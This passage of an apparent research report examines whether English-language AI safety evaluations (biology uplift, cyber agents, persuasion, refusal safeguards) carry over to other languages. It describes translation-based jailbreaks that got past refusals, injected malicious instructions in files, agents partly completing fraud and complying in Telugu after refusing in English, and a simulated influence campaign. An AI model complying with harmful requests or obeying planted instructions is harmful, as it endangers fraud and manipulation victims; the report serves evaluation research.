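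Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the contrast between the laboratory results and models' high benchmark scores. Experts write most benchmark questions in precise technical language, whereas a novice may not recognise an incomplete answer or know what to ask next. Novices may also use the models poorly. Forty per cent of those with models never uploaded an image, and people who used the models more did not succeed more often in the one task where this could be tested. Ho and Berg had warned that laboratory trials can overstate or understate risk. A trial that supplies the equipment removes an obstacle that a real attacker would face, but it also gives people less time than a determined attacker might have. Both trials used models from 2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced models.

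### Shared terms and everyday language

Capability is most likely to carry over where the content is the same in every language. A DNA sequence has the same four letters in a Thai question as in an English one, and chemical formulas, units and the Latin names of species change little or not at all. Many languages also borrow English laboratory terms. Amazon's evaluation includes questions based on images of 105 chemicals, in which the model must recognise a chemical from its structure and judge its hazard. A model should recognise a structure equally well whatever the language of the question, although its explanation of the hazard might be worse in languages other than English.

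Some weaknesses probably carry over as well. The models in the laboratory trial struggled with molecular cloning and often gave incorrect sequences and reagents. Participants who used them requested materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones. Nothing about this failure was specific to English, so it would probably have held back a Portuguese speaker too. By the same reasoning, a model that became better at analysing sequences would become more useful in every language.

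Much of the practical skill may depend little on language. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Viewers can learn much from a demonstration without following every word. Photographs of failed experiments also need no translation, and 60 per cent of the participants who had access to models uploaded images.

The argument from shared vocabulary is weaker for novices because it assumes that the user knows the vocabulary. An expert can name a problem with a technical term that is much the same in many languages, but a novice is more likely to say that something looks cloudy or that a step didn't work. The model then has to infer the technical problem from an everyday description and explain the solution in words the novice understands. Question sets that experts write in technical language test very little of this,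 so they probably understate the effect of language on novices, who most need help.

Long tasks make the problem worse. Participants in the laboratory trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Suppose a model seriously misunderstands 1 per cent of prompts in English and 3 per cent in another language, each independently. The chance of at least one misunderstanding in a day would be 21 per cent in English and 50 per cent in the other language. On a multiple-choice test, the same difference might lower the model's score by 2 points. Many misunderstandings would be harmless, because the user would notice and rephrase the question. But a novice would have trouble noticing, and a single wrong instruction can ruin several days of work.

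The computer-based trial provides some evidence that this kind of exchange matters. Access to language models raised the share of responses in which participants corrected a major error by an estimated 37 percentage points (confidence interval about 6 to 67). It did not significantly change how often participants explained things or did their own research. Zhang, Knight and colleagues infer that correcting errors may account for more of the improvement than explaining or finding information does. Of the participants with models, 83.1 per cent also tried to verify what the models told them. Correction and verification become harder if the model is less fluent in the user's language or there are fewer good sources to check against.

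These objections apply mainly to people who work entirely in their own language. Someone who knows a little English or uses translation software can ask the difficult questions in English and translate only the answers. Copying technical terms, sequences and formulas unchanged would prevent some of the worst translation errors.

Factual knowledge of biology and chemistry probably carries over well to languages with plenty of training text, while sustained help for a novice carries over less well. For low-resource languages, it is uncertain whether even factual knowledge carries over. The evidence is also weaker for chemistry than for biology. Chemical notation is at least as universal, but both uplift trials described here concerned biology.

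### What a multiple-choice gap leaves open

A model can score about the same in two languages but give novices much more uplift in one than in the other. Suppose that a model scores 60 per cent on a practical test in English and 58 per cent in language X. Novices using it in English score 42 per cent, which is 70 per cent of the model's own score, about the same share as on LAB-Bench in the computer-based trial. Novices using it in X find it harder to ask follow-up questions and check the answers, so they score only 29 per cent, half of the model's score. If both groups would have scored 20 per cent without the model, the uplift is 22 points in English and 9 in X.

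If the baseline in X were 5 per cent, the uplift there would be 24 points, more than in English, and the gap in scores would still be 2 points.

Question sets can also miss the area where uplift occurs. The sets in Amazon's report on Nova 2.0 Lite cover biology and chemistry, but the human study for the same model, with nearly 800 participants, found meaningful uplift in the radiological domain. Amazon added safeguards in response. Translating the biology and chemistry questions into other languages would not have revealed that uplift.

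A large gap between a model's scores in English and in another language is more informative than a small one. A model that did little better than guessing on WMDP in a low-resource language would be unlikely to guide a novice who worked only in that language through a difficult procedure. The English score would still be the relevant one for anyone who translated their questions into English.

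## Do cyber results in English carry over?

Cyber security is probably the domain in which language matters least. Linux commands, programming languages, network protocols and most of the error messages an agent sees are the same whatever language the user speaks. Many cyber evaluations are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the agent has to find a hidden string by exploiting a weakness in a program, file or server. Scoring depends on whether the string is correct, so writing clumsy Korean doesn't lower the model's score. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 professional-level tasks of this kind from four competitions, the hardest of which took human teams almost 25 hours.

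The instruction is also a small part of what the agent reads. It may be only a few sentences long, while the code and output can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Other parts of an attack depend much more on language. A long instruction may set conditions that the agent has to understand and remember. An agent inside a Brazilian company's network would find emails, manuals and file names in Portuguese. An attacker may also find it easier to trick an employee than to break the software, and tricking an employee takes a convincing message in a language the employee reads.

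### When only the instruction changes

Hofman, Brokman and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, translated the instructions for ordinary agent tasks into eleven languages but left the tools, code and documents in English. On 100 software repair tasks, the agent's average success rate was 1.3 percentage points lower in the other languages than in English. On 165 general assistant tasks, such as web research, it fell from 47.4 per cent in English to 35.8 per cent in the other languages.

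The design of the agents does not seem to explain the contrast. The agent that lost 12 points on the assistant tasks lost almost nothing on mathematics problems, which consist largely of notation. When the researchers ran every agent on the same model, GPT-5-mini, scores fell by 10 points on the assistant tasks and 0.3 on software repair. They argue that the loss grows with the share of the input in another language. They base this on only four benchmarks, which also differ in other ways.

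An analysis of the agents' first plans also supports the argument. Hofman and colleagues looked at tasks that an agent had solved in English but in none of the other languages. On the assistant tasks, the English plan matched the instruction more closely in 85.7 per cent of cases. For software repair the figure was only 25 per cent, so misunderstanding the request usually wasn't why that agent failed in other languages.

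Software repair is the closest of these tasks to hacking, since both involve reading unfamiliar code and testing changes to it. But a repair agent starts with a bug report describing the problem, while an attacker often has to find the weakness. The result is encouraging but indirect evidence that English cyber results carry over to other languages.

An attacker with ordinary translation software could also recover some of the loss. When the researchers translated each assistant task back into English before the agent saw it, the success rate rose to 42 per cent, about halfway back to the English score.

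### When the files change too

Hofman and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how robust agents are, because everything except the instruction stayed in English. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a simulated phone with email, a calendar and other apps, and translates the contents of the apps as well as the instructions into ten languages.

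All seven agents did worse outside English, by 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points when a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 82.7 to 73.6 per cent and GPT-5.4's from 68.4 to 58.5. None of the tasks involved hacking. They were everyday errands that a model has little reason to refuse, so the drop mostly reflects lower capability.

Some of the gap came from the test itself. For Opus 4.7, Caciolai and colleagues attribute 55 per cent of the gap to the agent, 35 per cent to faulty translation and 10 per cent to the grader rejecting good work. Opus 4.7 lost 14 points on a single attempt, so by this estimate only about 8 of them reflect the agent's ability. A developer that translated an English agent test and attributed the whole drop to the agent would considerably overstate its loss of ability.

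The kinds of error are relevant to cyber tasks. Almost all the extra failures arose because agents took the wrong number of actions or wrote inadequate messages, while their handling of quantities barely changed. Chinese, Japanese and Hindi caused the most trouble, partly because agents did not allow for names being written differently in different scripts. An agent searching a Japanese company's files would probably have the same problem with names.

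The gap also depended on how reliable the agent had to be. For Opus 4.7, it was 9.1 points when only one of three attempts had to succeed and 17.5 points when all three did. An English result should therefore carry over better to an attack that someone can easily repeat than to one where a single mistake would alert the defender.

Larger models did not close the gap. Among four versions of Qwen 3.5, a Chinese open-weight model, the gap was 8.1 points for the weakest and 12.7 for the strongest. English scores also rose, from about 18 to 32 per cent, so the gap as a share of the English score fell slightly, from about 45 to 40 per cent.

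### The 2025 joint exercise

*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes an early attempt to test cyber skills directly in languages other than English. The network, a group of government bodies that test AI models, reported "over 130,000 cybersecurity related prompts" and 40 agent tasks, but most of that volume is repetition.

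| Test | What the network ran | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Internal French benchmark | 13,000 prompts, ten times each (130,000 runs) | Not stated |
| Cybench | 40 agent tasks, ten times each in two languages (800 runs) | English and Korean |

Both tests used Mistral Large, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, with a limit of 100 messages per attempt. Japan and South Korea translated the cyber benchmarks into their own languages, so some of the 13,000 prompts may have been in Japanese or Korean, but the network gives no breakdown. Japan also used Cybench to compare Japanese with English, although the 800 runs include only English and Korean. The ten languages in the same announcement were used in a separate test of safeguards, which Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*.

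The network's statement contains no cyber scores for any language. Its findings are about method, such as the value of agreeing on prompts and software in advance. The exercise is evidence that governments consider the question worth testing, but it does not help answer it.

The scores might not have settled much anyway. In the network's next exercise, two other open-weight models succeeded in only about 8 and 10 per cent of their attempts at Cybench. Scores that low in English can't fall much further in another language, so a loss is hard to detect. At 10 per cent, a model would succeed in 40 of 400 English attempts. If its success rate were a fifth lower in Korean, it would succeed in 32, and chance could easily produce that difference because successes tend to cluster on a few easy tasks.

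### The joint agent exercise

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe the network's next exercise, which tested agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber security. The network translated only leakage and fraud tasks into other languages: Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. In the cyber part, the testers varied the model's randomness setting, the number of attempts, the token limit, the prompt and the tools, but not the language. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by UK AISI, the British institute that led the cyber part, also lists languages only for leakage and fraud.

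The testers ran the cyber evaluations on Cybench and Intercode, a set of 79 easier tasks, and found that rewording the agent's general instructions had no significant effect on success. If the exact wording matters little, a competent translation may not change the results much either, though they tried only two alternative wordings, both in English.

The other, less reassuring hint comes from an Intercode task that gave the wrong name for a file. This mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. A translator who altered a file name could cause similar failures, which would look like a loss of hacking ability.

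To test for leakage and fraud, the network gave each of two agents 156 tasks per language. One agent used a larger, closed-weight model and the other a smaller, open-weight model. The network did not name either model. In 93 tasks, the user openly asked for something harmful. In 38, the request was harmless but a file or web page contained a malicious instruction. The other 25 were harmless requests that an agent could handle unsafely, for example by sending private details to the wrong person. All the tools were simulated.

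The 93 openly harmful tasks give the clearest measure of refusal, because the agent passed only if it refused outright.

| Language | Larger model refused (%) | Smaller model refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 49 | 33 |
| Japanese | 44 | 27 |
| French | 43 | not given |
| Hindi | 41 | 31 |
| Kiswahili | 33 | 13 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 31 | 26 |
| Telugu | 22 | 19 |

The French, Kiswahili and Mandarin figures combine separate results for fraud and leakage. With 93 tasks and a single run, a gap of 5 to 8 points could easily be due to chance. The larger model's drop in Telugu is too big to dismiss as chance, and its drops in Kiswahili and Mandarin are probably real too.

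The national teams report only overall pass rates for Farsi and Korean. The larger model scored 47 per cent in Farsi and 57 per cent in English. In the Korean team's results, it scored 40 per cent in Korean and 60 per cent in English. The smaller model scored only about 4 points lower in Farsi and Korean than in English, and it did better in French (35 per cent) than in English (24 per cent). Averaged over both models, scores were only marginally higher in English, and Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across languages and types of task.

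The testing teams caution against reading much into small differences, because machine translation needed heavy correction, names in a task sometimes no longer matched the names in its tools, and people disagreed about what counted as safe. The Australian team reports that the smaller model passed 12 per cent of the 25 harmless English tasks, while the Japanese team reports 28 per cent, a difference of four tasks. Automated grading would not have solved the problem. The two judge models disagreed with human annotators in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

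### Refusal and failure

An agent that doesn't refuse may still be unable to do what the user wants. The pass rates don't show whether it could, because an agent failed an openly harmful task whether it completed all of it or only part. Agents also failed harmless tasks if they couldn't operate the tools, so a low overall pass rate can mean poor safeguards, poor skills or both.

The Canadian team, which assessed Farsi and Telugu, went furthest in separating refusal from inability. In the fraud tasks, the larger model carried out part of the harmful activity in 36 per cent of cases in Telugu and 14 per cent in English. The smaller model did so in 22 per cent of cases in Telugu and 6 per cent in English. In the leakage tasks, the larger model failed for technical reasons about 14 per cent of the time in Telugu and 1.3 per cent in English. The larger model was therefore less likely to refuse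 in Telugu, but also less able to finish the task.

The smaller model scored 8 points better on leakage in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team doubts that the model was more careful in Farsi. Both agents had many more failed tool calls in Farsi, and the team suspects that they often resisted malicious instructions hidden in files because they could not follow them. The team expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

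Suppose, for example, that an agent refuses 50 per cent of harmful tasks in English and completes 80 per cent of the rest, or 40 per cent overall. In another language it refuses only 20 per cent but completes half of the rest, which is also 40 per cent overall, so the two languages look equally risky. If a new model has the same refusal rates but completes 80 per cent of the tasks it doesn't refuse in either language, the agent will complete 64 per cent of harmful tasks in the other language and still only 40 per cent in English.

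The published data do not allow the same calculation for the real agents. Partial completion is an imperfect measure of incapacity, because some annotators also used that label when an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. The test itself also caused some failures. In Telugu, agents sometimes converted a name back into the Latin alphabet, and the simulated tool then failed to find it. For most of the other languages, the national teams report pass rates but give little detail on how much of each harmful task the agent finished.

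### The attacker's language and the victim's

Seah and colleagues chose fraud partly because criminals already use generative AI for it. They cite a January 2025 report by Google's threat intelligence group, which they say documents the use of AI to write phishing emails, messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money. Language matters in phishing even if every attacker speaks English, because the message has to be in a language the victim reads.

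An attacker who writes to victims in one language may instruct the model in another. Someone can ask in English for an email in Kiswahili, and a test with English prompts and English emails would miss both this case and requests made in Kiswahili. A cyber evaluation should therefore record the language of the instruction, of the files and tools, and of anything the agent writes to a person. Hofman and colleagues varied the first, Caciolai and colleagues varied all three together, and the published tests of hacking skill give little information about any of them.

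Fraud also depends on local knowledge. For the joint exercise, Kenya wrote ten tasks about phishing and impersonation, some involving Kenyan phone and mobile payment companies. For Hindi, the testers replaced these companies with Indian ones. On one of the impersonation tasks, both agents refused in English and complied in Telugu. One task is weak evidence, but an English benchmark built around American banks might leave out this type of fraud.

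### Which English results can stand for other languages

English results are most likely to carry over for tasks that are almost entirely code, such as finding a flaw in a program or solving a typical capture-the-flag exercise. If only the instruction is translated, it is reasonable to expect a similar score in languages with plenty of training text. This expectation is based on results from software repair, because no published scores compare the same hacking tasks across languages. Expecting a similar score in low-resource languages such as Telugu or Kiswahili is a guess.

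When an agent has to work through another organisation's emails and documents, its English score is better treated as an upper limit on how well it would do in another language. The best agents scored about 9 or 10 points lower in other languages on everyday tasks of this kind, and bad translation caused part of that drop. An agent could still exceed its English score if the task depends on local knowledge that the English test didn't cover.

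Evaluators need to test deceptive messages separately in the victim's language, because a model's coding skill doesn't predict how convincing its messages are in Hindi. They need to test refusal rates separately too. The larger model in the joint exercise refused less than half as many harmful tasks in Telugu as in English, and its English results would not have predicted this gap.

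## Do persuasion results in English carry over?

Persuasion depends on language more directly than biology or hacking does. Laboratory advice only has to be understood, and an agent's code only has to work, but persuasive text has to change someone's mind, so the capability includes fluency and register (the level of formality that suits the situation). Someone writing in Polish or German has to choose between formal and familiar ways of addressing a stranger, and the wrong choice can make a message sound rude or automated. Local knowledge also matters, because an argument about hospital waiting times is more convincing if it names the right ministry.

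As with phishing, the persuader has to use a language the target understands. A voter can also close the conversation if a reply is unclear, whereas a novice who needs an answer will ask again.

These are reasons to expect models to be less persuasive outside English, but not necessarily to provide less uplift. A foreign influence operation with few people who can write the target language well would produce weak text on its own, so even passable prose from a model could help it a lot.

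### AI against expert persuaders

The strongest evidence in English comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people, all fluent in English. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. Conversations about policy typically lasted 14 minutes.

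The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 56 elite debaters and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours on research. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The top performers among the tournament winners, debaters and canvassers could win up to £1,000.

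| Human persuaders | Shift in attitude against control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All four leads were statistically significant. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters' effect rose by 1.0 point, which could easily be chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

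The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

In a follow-up five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. No effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months.

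The AI's lead probably came from the number of factual claims it made, and this matters for other languages. The models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. Accuracy mattered little, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

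If the volume of claims is what persuades people, a model could remain persuasive in a language it writes less well, because it would still make claims much faster than a person. Gaps in its knowledge of local politics might not make it much less persuasive either, since inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. But even the slowed-down AI wrote in English, its strongest language, about British policies. The experiments did not test how people respond to clumsy prose, or to a mistake that any local reader would notice.

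Some evidence also suggests that persuasion depends only modestly on general ability. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe an earlier study, also led by Hackenburg, of 19 models and nearly 77,000 participants. A tenfold increase in a model's computing power added about 1.6 percentage points to its persuasive effect, while training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 50 per cent more effective. If working in Hindi weakened a model as much as a tenfold cut in computing power, its effect would fall by only about 1.6 points. The actual loss could be much larger, because a model's size affects its Hindi and its English differently.

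Much of the wider evidence has the same limitation. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, mainly from English-speaking countries. They concluded that models can match human persuaders, but had too few studies to identify what makes one model or setting more persuasive than another. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) restricted its sample to Americans whose first language was English. This is a sensible way to reduce variation in a single experiment, but it prevents any comparison between languages.

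### An experiment in Polish

An experiment on the 2025 Polish presidential election provides direct evidence from another language. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for one of the two main candidates in the American, Canadian and Polish elections. In Poland, 2,118 people completed the study. They talked in Polish to a GPT model or to one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which argued for either the centrist-liberal Rafał Trzaskowski or the right-wing Karol Nawrocki.

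The table gives the models' effect on how people said they would vote. Each figure compares people whose model supported the candidate with people whose model supported the opponent. The Canadian and Polish figures are for models that were allowed to use facts and adapt to the person.

| Election | Language | People who completed the study | Effect on stated vote, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
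|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | English | 2,306 | Harris 3.1 (1.8 to 4.4); Trump 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) |
| Canada, 2025 | English in the published examples | 1,530 | Carney 8.4 (5.1 to 11.8); Poilievre 9.8 (6.7 to 12.9) |
| Poland, 2025 | Polish | 2,118 | Trzaskowski 9.5 (4.5 to 14.4); Nawrocki 6.3 (2.2 to 10.3) |

Models can clearly persuade people in Polish. Their effect on how people said they would vote was two to three times as large in Poland as in the United States, and similar to their effect in Canada. An independent summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* gives average effects of about 9.9 points in Poland, 10 in Canada and 2.9 in the United States on a 0–100 scale of preference between the candidates.

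The models' method of persuasion also seems to carry over. Lin and colleagues told some models not to use facts or evidence. Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* reports that this reduced the effect in Poland by 78 per cent. In Canada, the effect fell by more than half. This fits the British finding that conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive. However, the differences between strategies were not statistically significant for how people in Poland said they would vote, so the evidence depends on the more sensitive preference scale.

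The published instructions to the models are in English, including one that sets the conversation's language. If the researchers used them as published, someone who knows no Polish could direct a persuasive conversation in Polish, although they would struggle to check the result.

The Polish experiment has two major limitations as evidence about language. No Polish participants had the same conversation in English, so the experiment can't separate the effect of language from everything else that differs between Poland and the other countries. It also had no human persuaders, so it couldn't measure how much better AI was than a person, as the British experiments did, which is close to a measure of uplift. A skilled Polish canvasser might have done as well as the AI or better.

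Polish is also a fairly easy case, because it has far more digital text than Telugu or Kiswahili. A good result in Polish makes a good result in German more likely, but it is little evidence either way about low-resource languages.

Research on automated persuasion in other languages predates these models, but it did not always test the quality of the language. *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions* (2021) reports an experiment in Spanish, with 441 participants, on whether an algorithm's recommendations could change people's preferences among candidates they saw only in photographs. The experiment tested whether people defer to an algorithm, and it had no English group for comparison.

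### Language, audience and local information

At least three factors could explain why the effect was larger in Poland than in the United States: the models' skill in Polish, the views people already held, and the information available about the election. These factors can work in opposite directions. For example, the effect would be 7 points larger in Poland if imperfect Polish reduced it by 2 points and less settled opinions added 9, but also if language made no difference and less settled opinions added 7. The overall difference alone therefore can't show whether the models were less persuasive in Polish.

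The models' skill in Polish is the least likely explanation for the larger effect. Models are generally trained on much more English than Polish, and the effect in Canada was about as large as the one in Poland, though the Canadian conversations were apparently in English. The models could still be weaker in Polish than in English, since a more persuadable audience could hide the difference.

The audience's earlier views are a more plausible explanation. Donald Trump had already served a term as president, so most American voters had a firm opinion of him, whereas Mark Carney had only just entered electoral politics in Canada. In the British experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who initially agreed less with the policy and 3.7 among those who agreed more. Part of that difference may exist because people who already agree have less room to move. Even so,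 the 5-point difference is about as large as the AI's whole lead over the elite debaters, and it appeared when everyone was using English.

Results also varied greatly within the United States. In the same project, Lin and colleagues had models argue for or against a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among people without strong views, those who heard the case for the proposal ended up about 22.7 points apart from those who heard the case against, according to the independent summary. That gap is more than twice the Polish effect, though the estimate comes from only 193 people. In the US presidential election, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters by 1.51, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. So the topic and the audience can change the result by more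 than the difference between the American and Polish elections.

How much the audience trusts the model at the start may also matter. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less effective at correcting economic misconceptions when people perceived it as politically biased. People in some countries might be more suspicious of an American or Chinese model than people in others, however well it writes. What participants in the election study believed about the AI is not entirely clear. Nature Asia (2025) reports that they knew it would try to persuade them, but Lin and colleagues describe telling the American participants that it was neutral and revealing its instructions afterwards.

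In the British experiments, the AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. A model might therefore be more persuasive where people have little reliable news about a topic. But if little has been published in their language, the model may have fewer facts to use, unless it invents them or can draw on sources in other languages.

A model's training data can also favour one side. In all three countries, models supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones. Vargiu and Nai suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in models' knowledge. These imbalances could differ between languages, so fact-checking a model's English arguments would not show how accurate its arguments are in Polish or Arabic.

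A study could isolate the effect of language by recruiting bilingual people in one country and randomly assigning them to have the same conversation in either language. The two groups would then have similar earlier views and access to news. The result would measure the model's skill in the language fairly well, but it might not apply to people who speak only one language, who may know less about arguments made elsewhere.

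Whether the difference came from the language or the voters matters less to a developer that wants an upper bound, because in either case the American election result was not an upper bound on the effect in Poland. The Massachusetts result was higher than the Polish one, so English tests on a wider range of topics and audiences might have given a more cautious estimate. But the developer couldn't be sure it had found the most persuadable audience, and it still wouldn't know how well the model writes in other languages.

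### A simulated influence campaign

Conversation is one part of an influence operation, which also needs accounts, a plan and a way to respond when a platform removes its posts. Anthropic tests whether a model can run the whole operation. Its latest results are in the September 2026 system card (the report it publishes with a model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards.

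In the test, a helpful-only version of the model has to run a campaign lasting several weeks across several simulated social media platforms, with obstacles such as account bans and posting limits. The goal in one scenario is to reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate, and in the other to inflame divisions between groups in a country with emotional, culturally tailored messages. The model attempts each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels, and Anthropic reports the median score at the hardest level.

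Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 out of 32 for voter suppression and 28.5 for polarisation, compared with 24.0 and 23.5 for the earlier Mythos 5. The versions with normal refusal training declined to take part in either scenario.

Anthropic compares these scores with two capability thresholds for harmful manipulation. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive operation from start to finish with less than 10 per cent human oversight, and can also build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

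Mythos 5.1 scored in the range associated with Tier 2, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive. The model was at or near the test's maximum score, so the test no longer distinguished well between levels of ability near the threshold. The test also used targets simulated by Claude, and success with them may not carry over to real people. Anthropic's caution is reasonable, but an inconclusive result should not be treated as reassuring, because it does not show that the model was below the threshold.

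Anthropic's description of the test does not give the language or the country. If the campaigns were in English, the result would probably carry over better for Tier 1 than for Tier 2. Creating accounts, scheduling posts and tracking how many people respond are similar tasks in any language, but building trust with someone over several weeks, finding a particular society's divisions and writing messages that inflame them are not.

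Translating the test into Hindi would not be enough to show whether the English results carry over. If Claude both wrote the messages and played the Hindi speaker judging them, the simulated speaker might accept phrases that a real one would find unnatural, and might share Claude's mistakes about Indian politics. Simulated targets could then be equally persuaded in English and Hindi even if real people were not. At a minimum, Hindi speakers would have to read the messages, and a test of lasting changes in belief would need human participants.

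The system card's definitions of Tier 1 and Tier 2 do not mention language, so it is unclear whether a model that met Tier 2 only in English, or only in another language, would count as having reached it. The definitions come from Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which documents how the company meets legal requirements, including California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. Anthropic therefore still tracks manipulation as a separate risk, but this does not show whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta do.

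## Do safeguards hold as well outside English?

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on examples of harmful requests and suitable replies. According to the Frontier Model Forum, safety training rarely takes place in languages other than English, and when it does, it covers only a handful that have plenty of text available. The model has to generalise from this training to every other language it understands.

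### Why refusal may transfer unevenly

A model shares much of its knowledge across languages, so a refusal it learned in English can also work in French or Thai. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) concludes that the same pattern of internal activity produces refusals in every language where a model refuses reliably. But models do not refuse reliably in every language. The researchers gave three small open models 572 translated harmful requests in each of 14 languages. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 82.9 per cent of the requests in Yoruba, a West African language, and Qwen2.5-7B with 74.9 per cent.

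A model might comply with a harmful request in another language because it doesn't detect the harm, or because it detects the harm but hasn't learned to refuse in that language. *PowerBench* (2026) describes a study of four open models that supports the second explanation. The models' internal activity reflected the meaning of harmful prompts in four African languages but did not trigger the refusal mechanism they had learned in English. This failure is more worrying because a model that can interpret a request may well be able to fulfil it.

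Refusal may also depend on English wording. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English, many about race or ethnicity, and none in Swahili. Google's Gemini refused none in either language. The paper infers that GPT-5.2 was reacting to English phrases rather than to the ideas in the prompts, though the researchers could not inspect the mechanism. GPT-5.2's refusals were mistakes, so it behaved better in Swahili, but a refusal that depends on English phrases would also be missing in Swahili when it was needed.

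Safeguards also transfer unevenly to well-resourced languages. *AI Safety Lost in Translation* (2026) found that most of the models it tested were less safe in Italian than in English. Extra safety training in English sometimes failed to help in Italian and made some models worse. Training in both languages did not reliably fix the problem either.

A classifier can fail separately from the model it screens because it is a different model with its own training data. Suppose that in English the main model fails to refuse 10 per cent of harmful requests and the classifier misses 10 per cent. If the failures are independent, 1 per cent get past both. In another language, the main model fails to refuse 20 per cent and the classifier misses 30 per cent, so 6 per cent get past both. Someone who tested only refusals would see the failure rate double, but the released product would let through six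 times as many harmful requests. In practice the failures probably overlap, because the same unusual phrase can cause both models to fail.

### The studies of 2023 and 2024

Early research suggested that the less text a language has, the weaker the safeguards. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts the best-known result, from Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023). Translating unsafe English prompts into low-resource languages raised the rate at which they got past GPT-4's safeguards from under 1 per cent to 79 per cent. Rates were much lower in languages with more text. A 2024 study found that harmful content was about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when the user had no harmful intent. *All Languages Matter* (2023) reported that four models were much less safe in other languages than in English, with Bengali, Hindi and Japanese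 the worst.

Those models are now obsolete, and the gap appears to have narrowed. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B responded unsafely to none of 75 English prompts and to 35 of 375 prompts (9.3 per cent) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. According to the paper, the lower figure is consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. However, the test used a different model and different prompts, so the fall from 79 to 9.3 per cent does not measure improvement.

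Results for the same model can depend heavily on the test. Even if all 35 unsafe responses had been in Yoruba, Llama-3.1-8B would have failed on 47 per cent of the Yoruba prompts, far below the 82.9 per cent in the 2025 study.

### A study of 61 model configurations

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate the causes of such failures. They used 315 prompts from MultiJail, a set of requests meant to elicit harmful answers, in English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. They tested 61 configurations of 16 base models, running most models at four settings that controlled how random the answers were. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each language, and GPT-5.2 graded the 1.9 million responses.

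The researchers modelled the probability of a safe response as

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The terms are:

- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the expression inside the square brackets is 0, the probability is 50 per cent.
- α is how sharply a prompt distinguishes safer models from less safe ones.
- θ is the model's general tendency to respond safely.
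- δ is how much that tendency changes in a particular language. A negative value means that the model is less safe there.
- β is how difficult the prompt is to handle safely in English.
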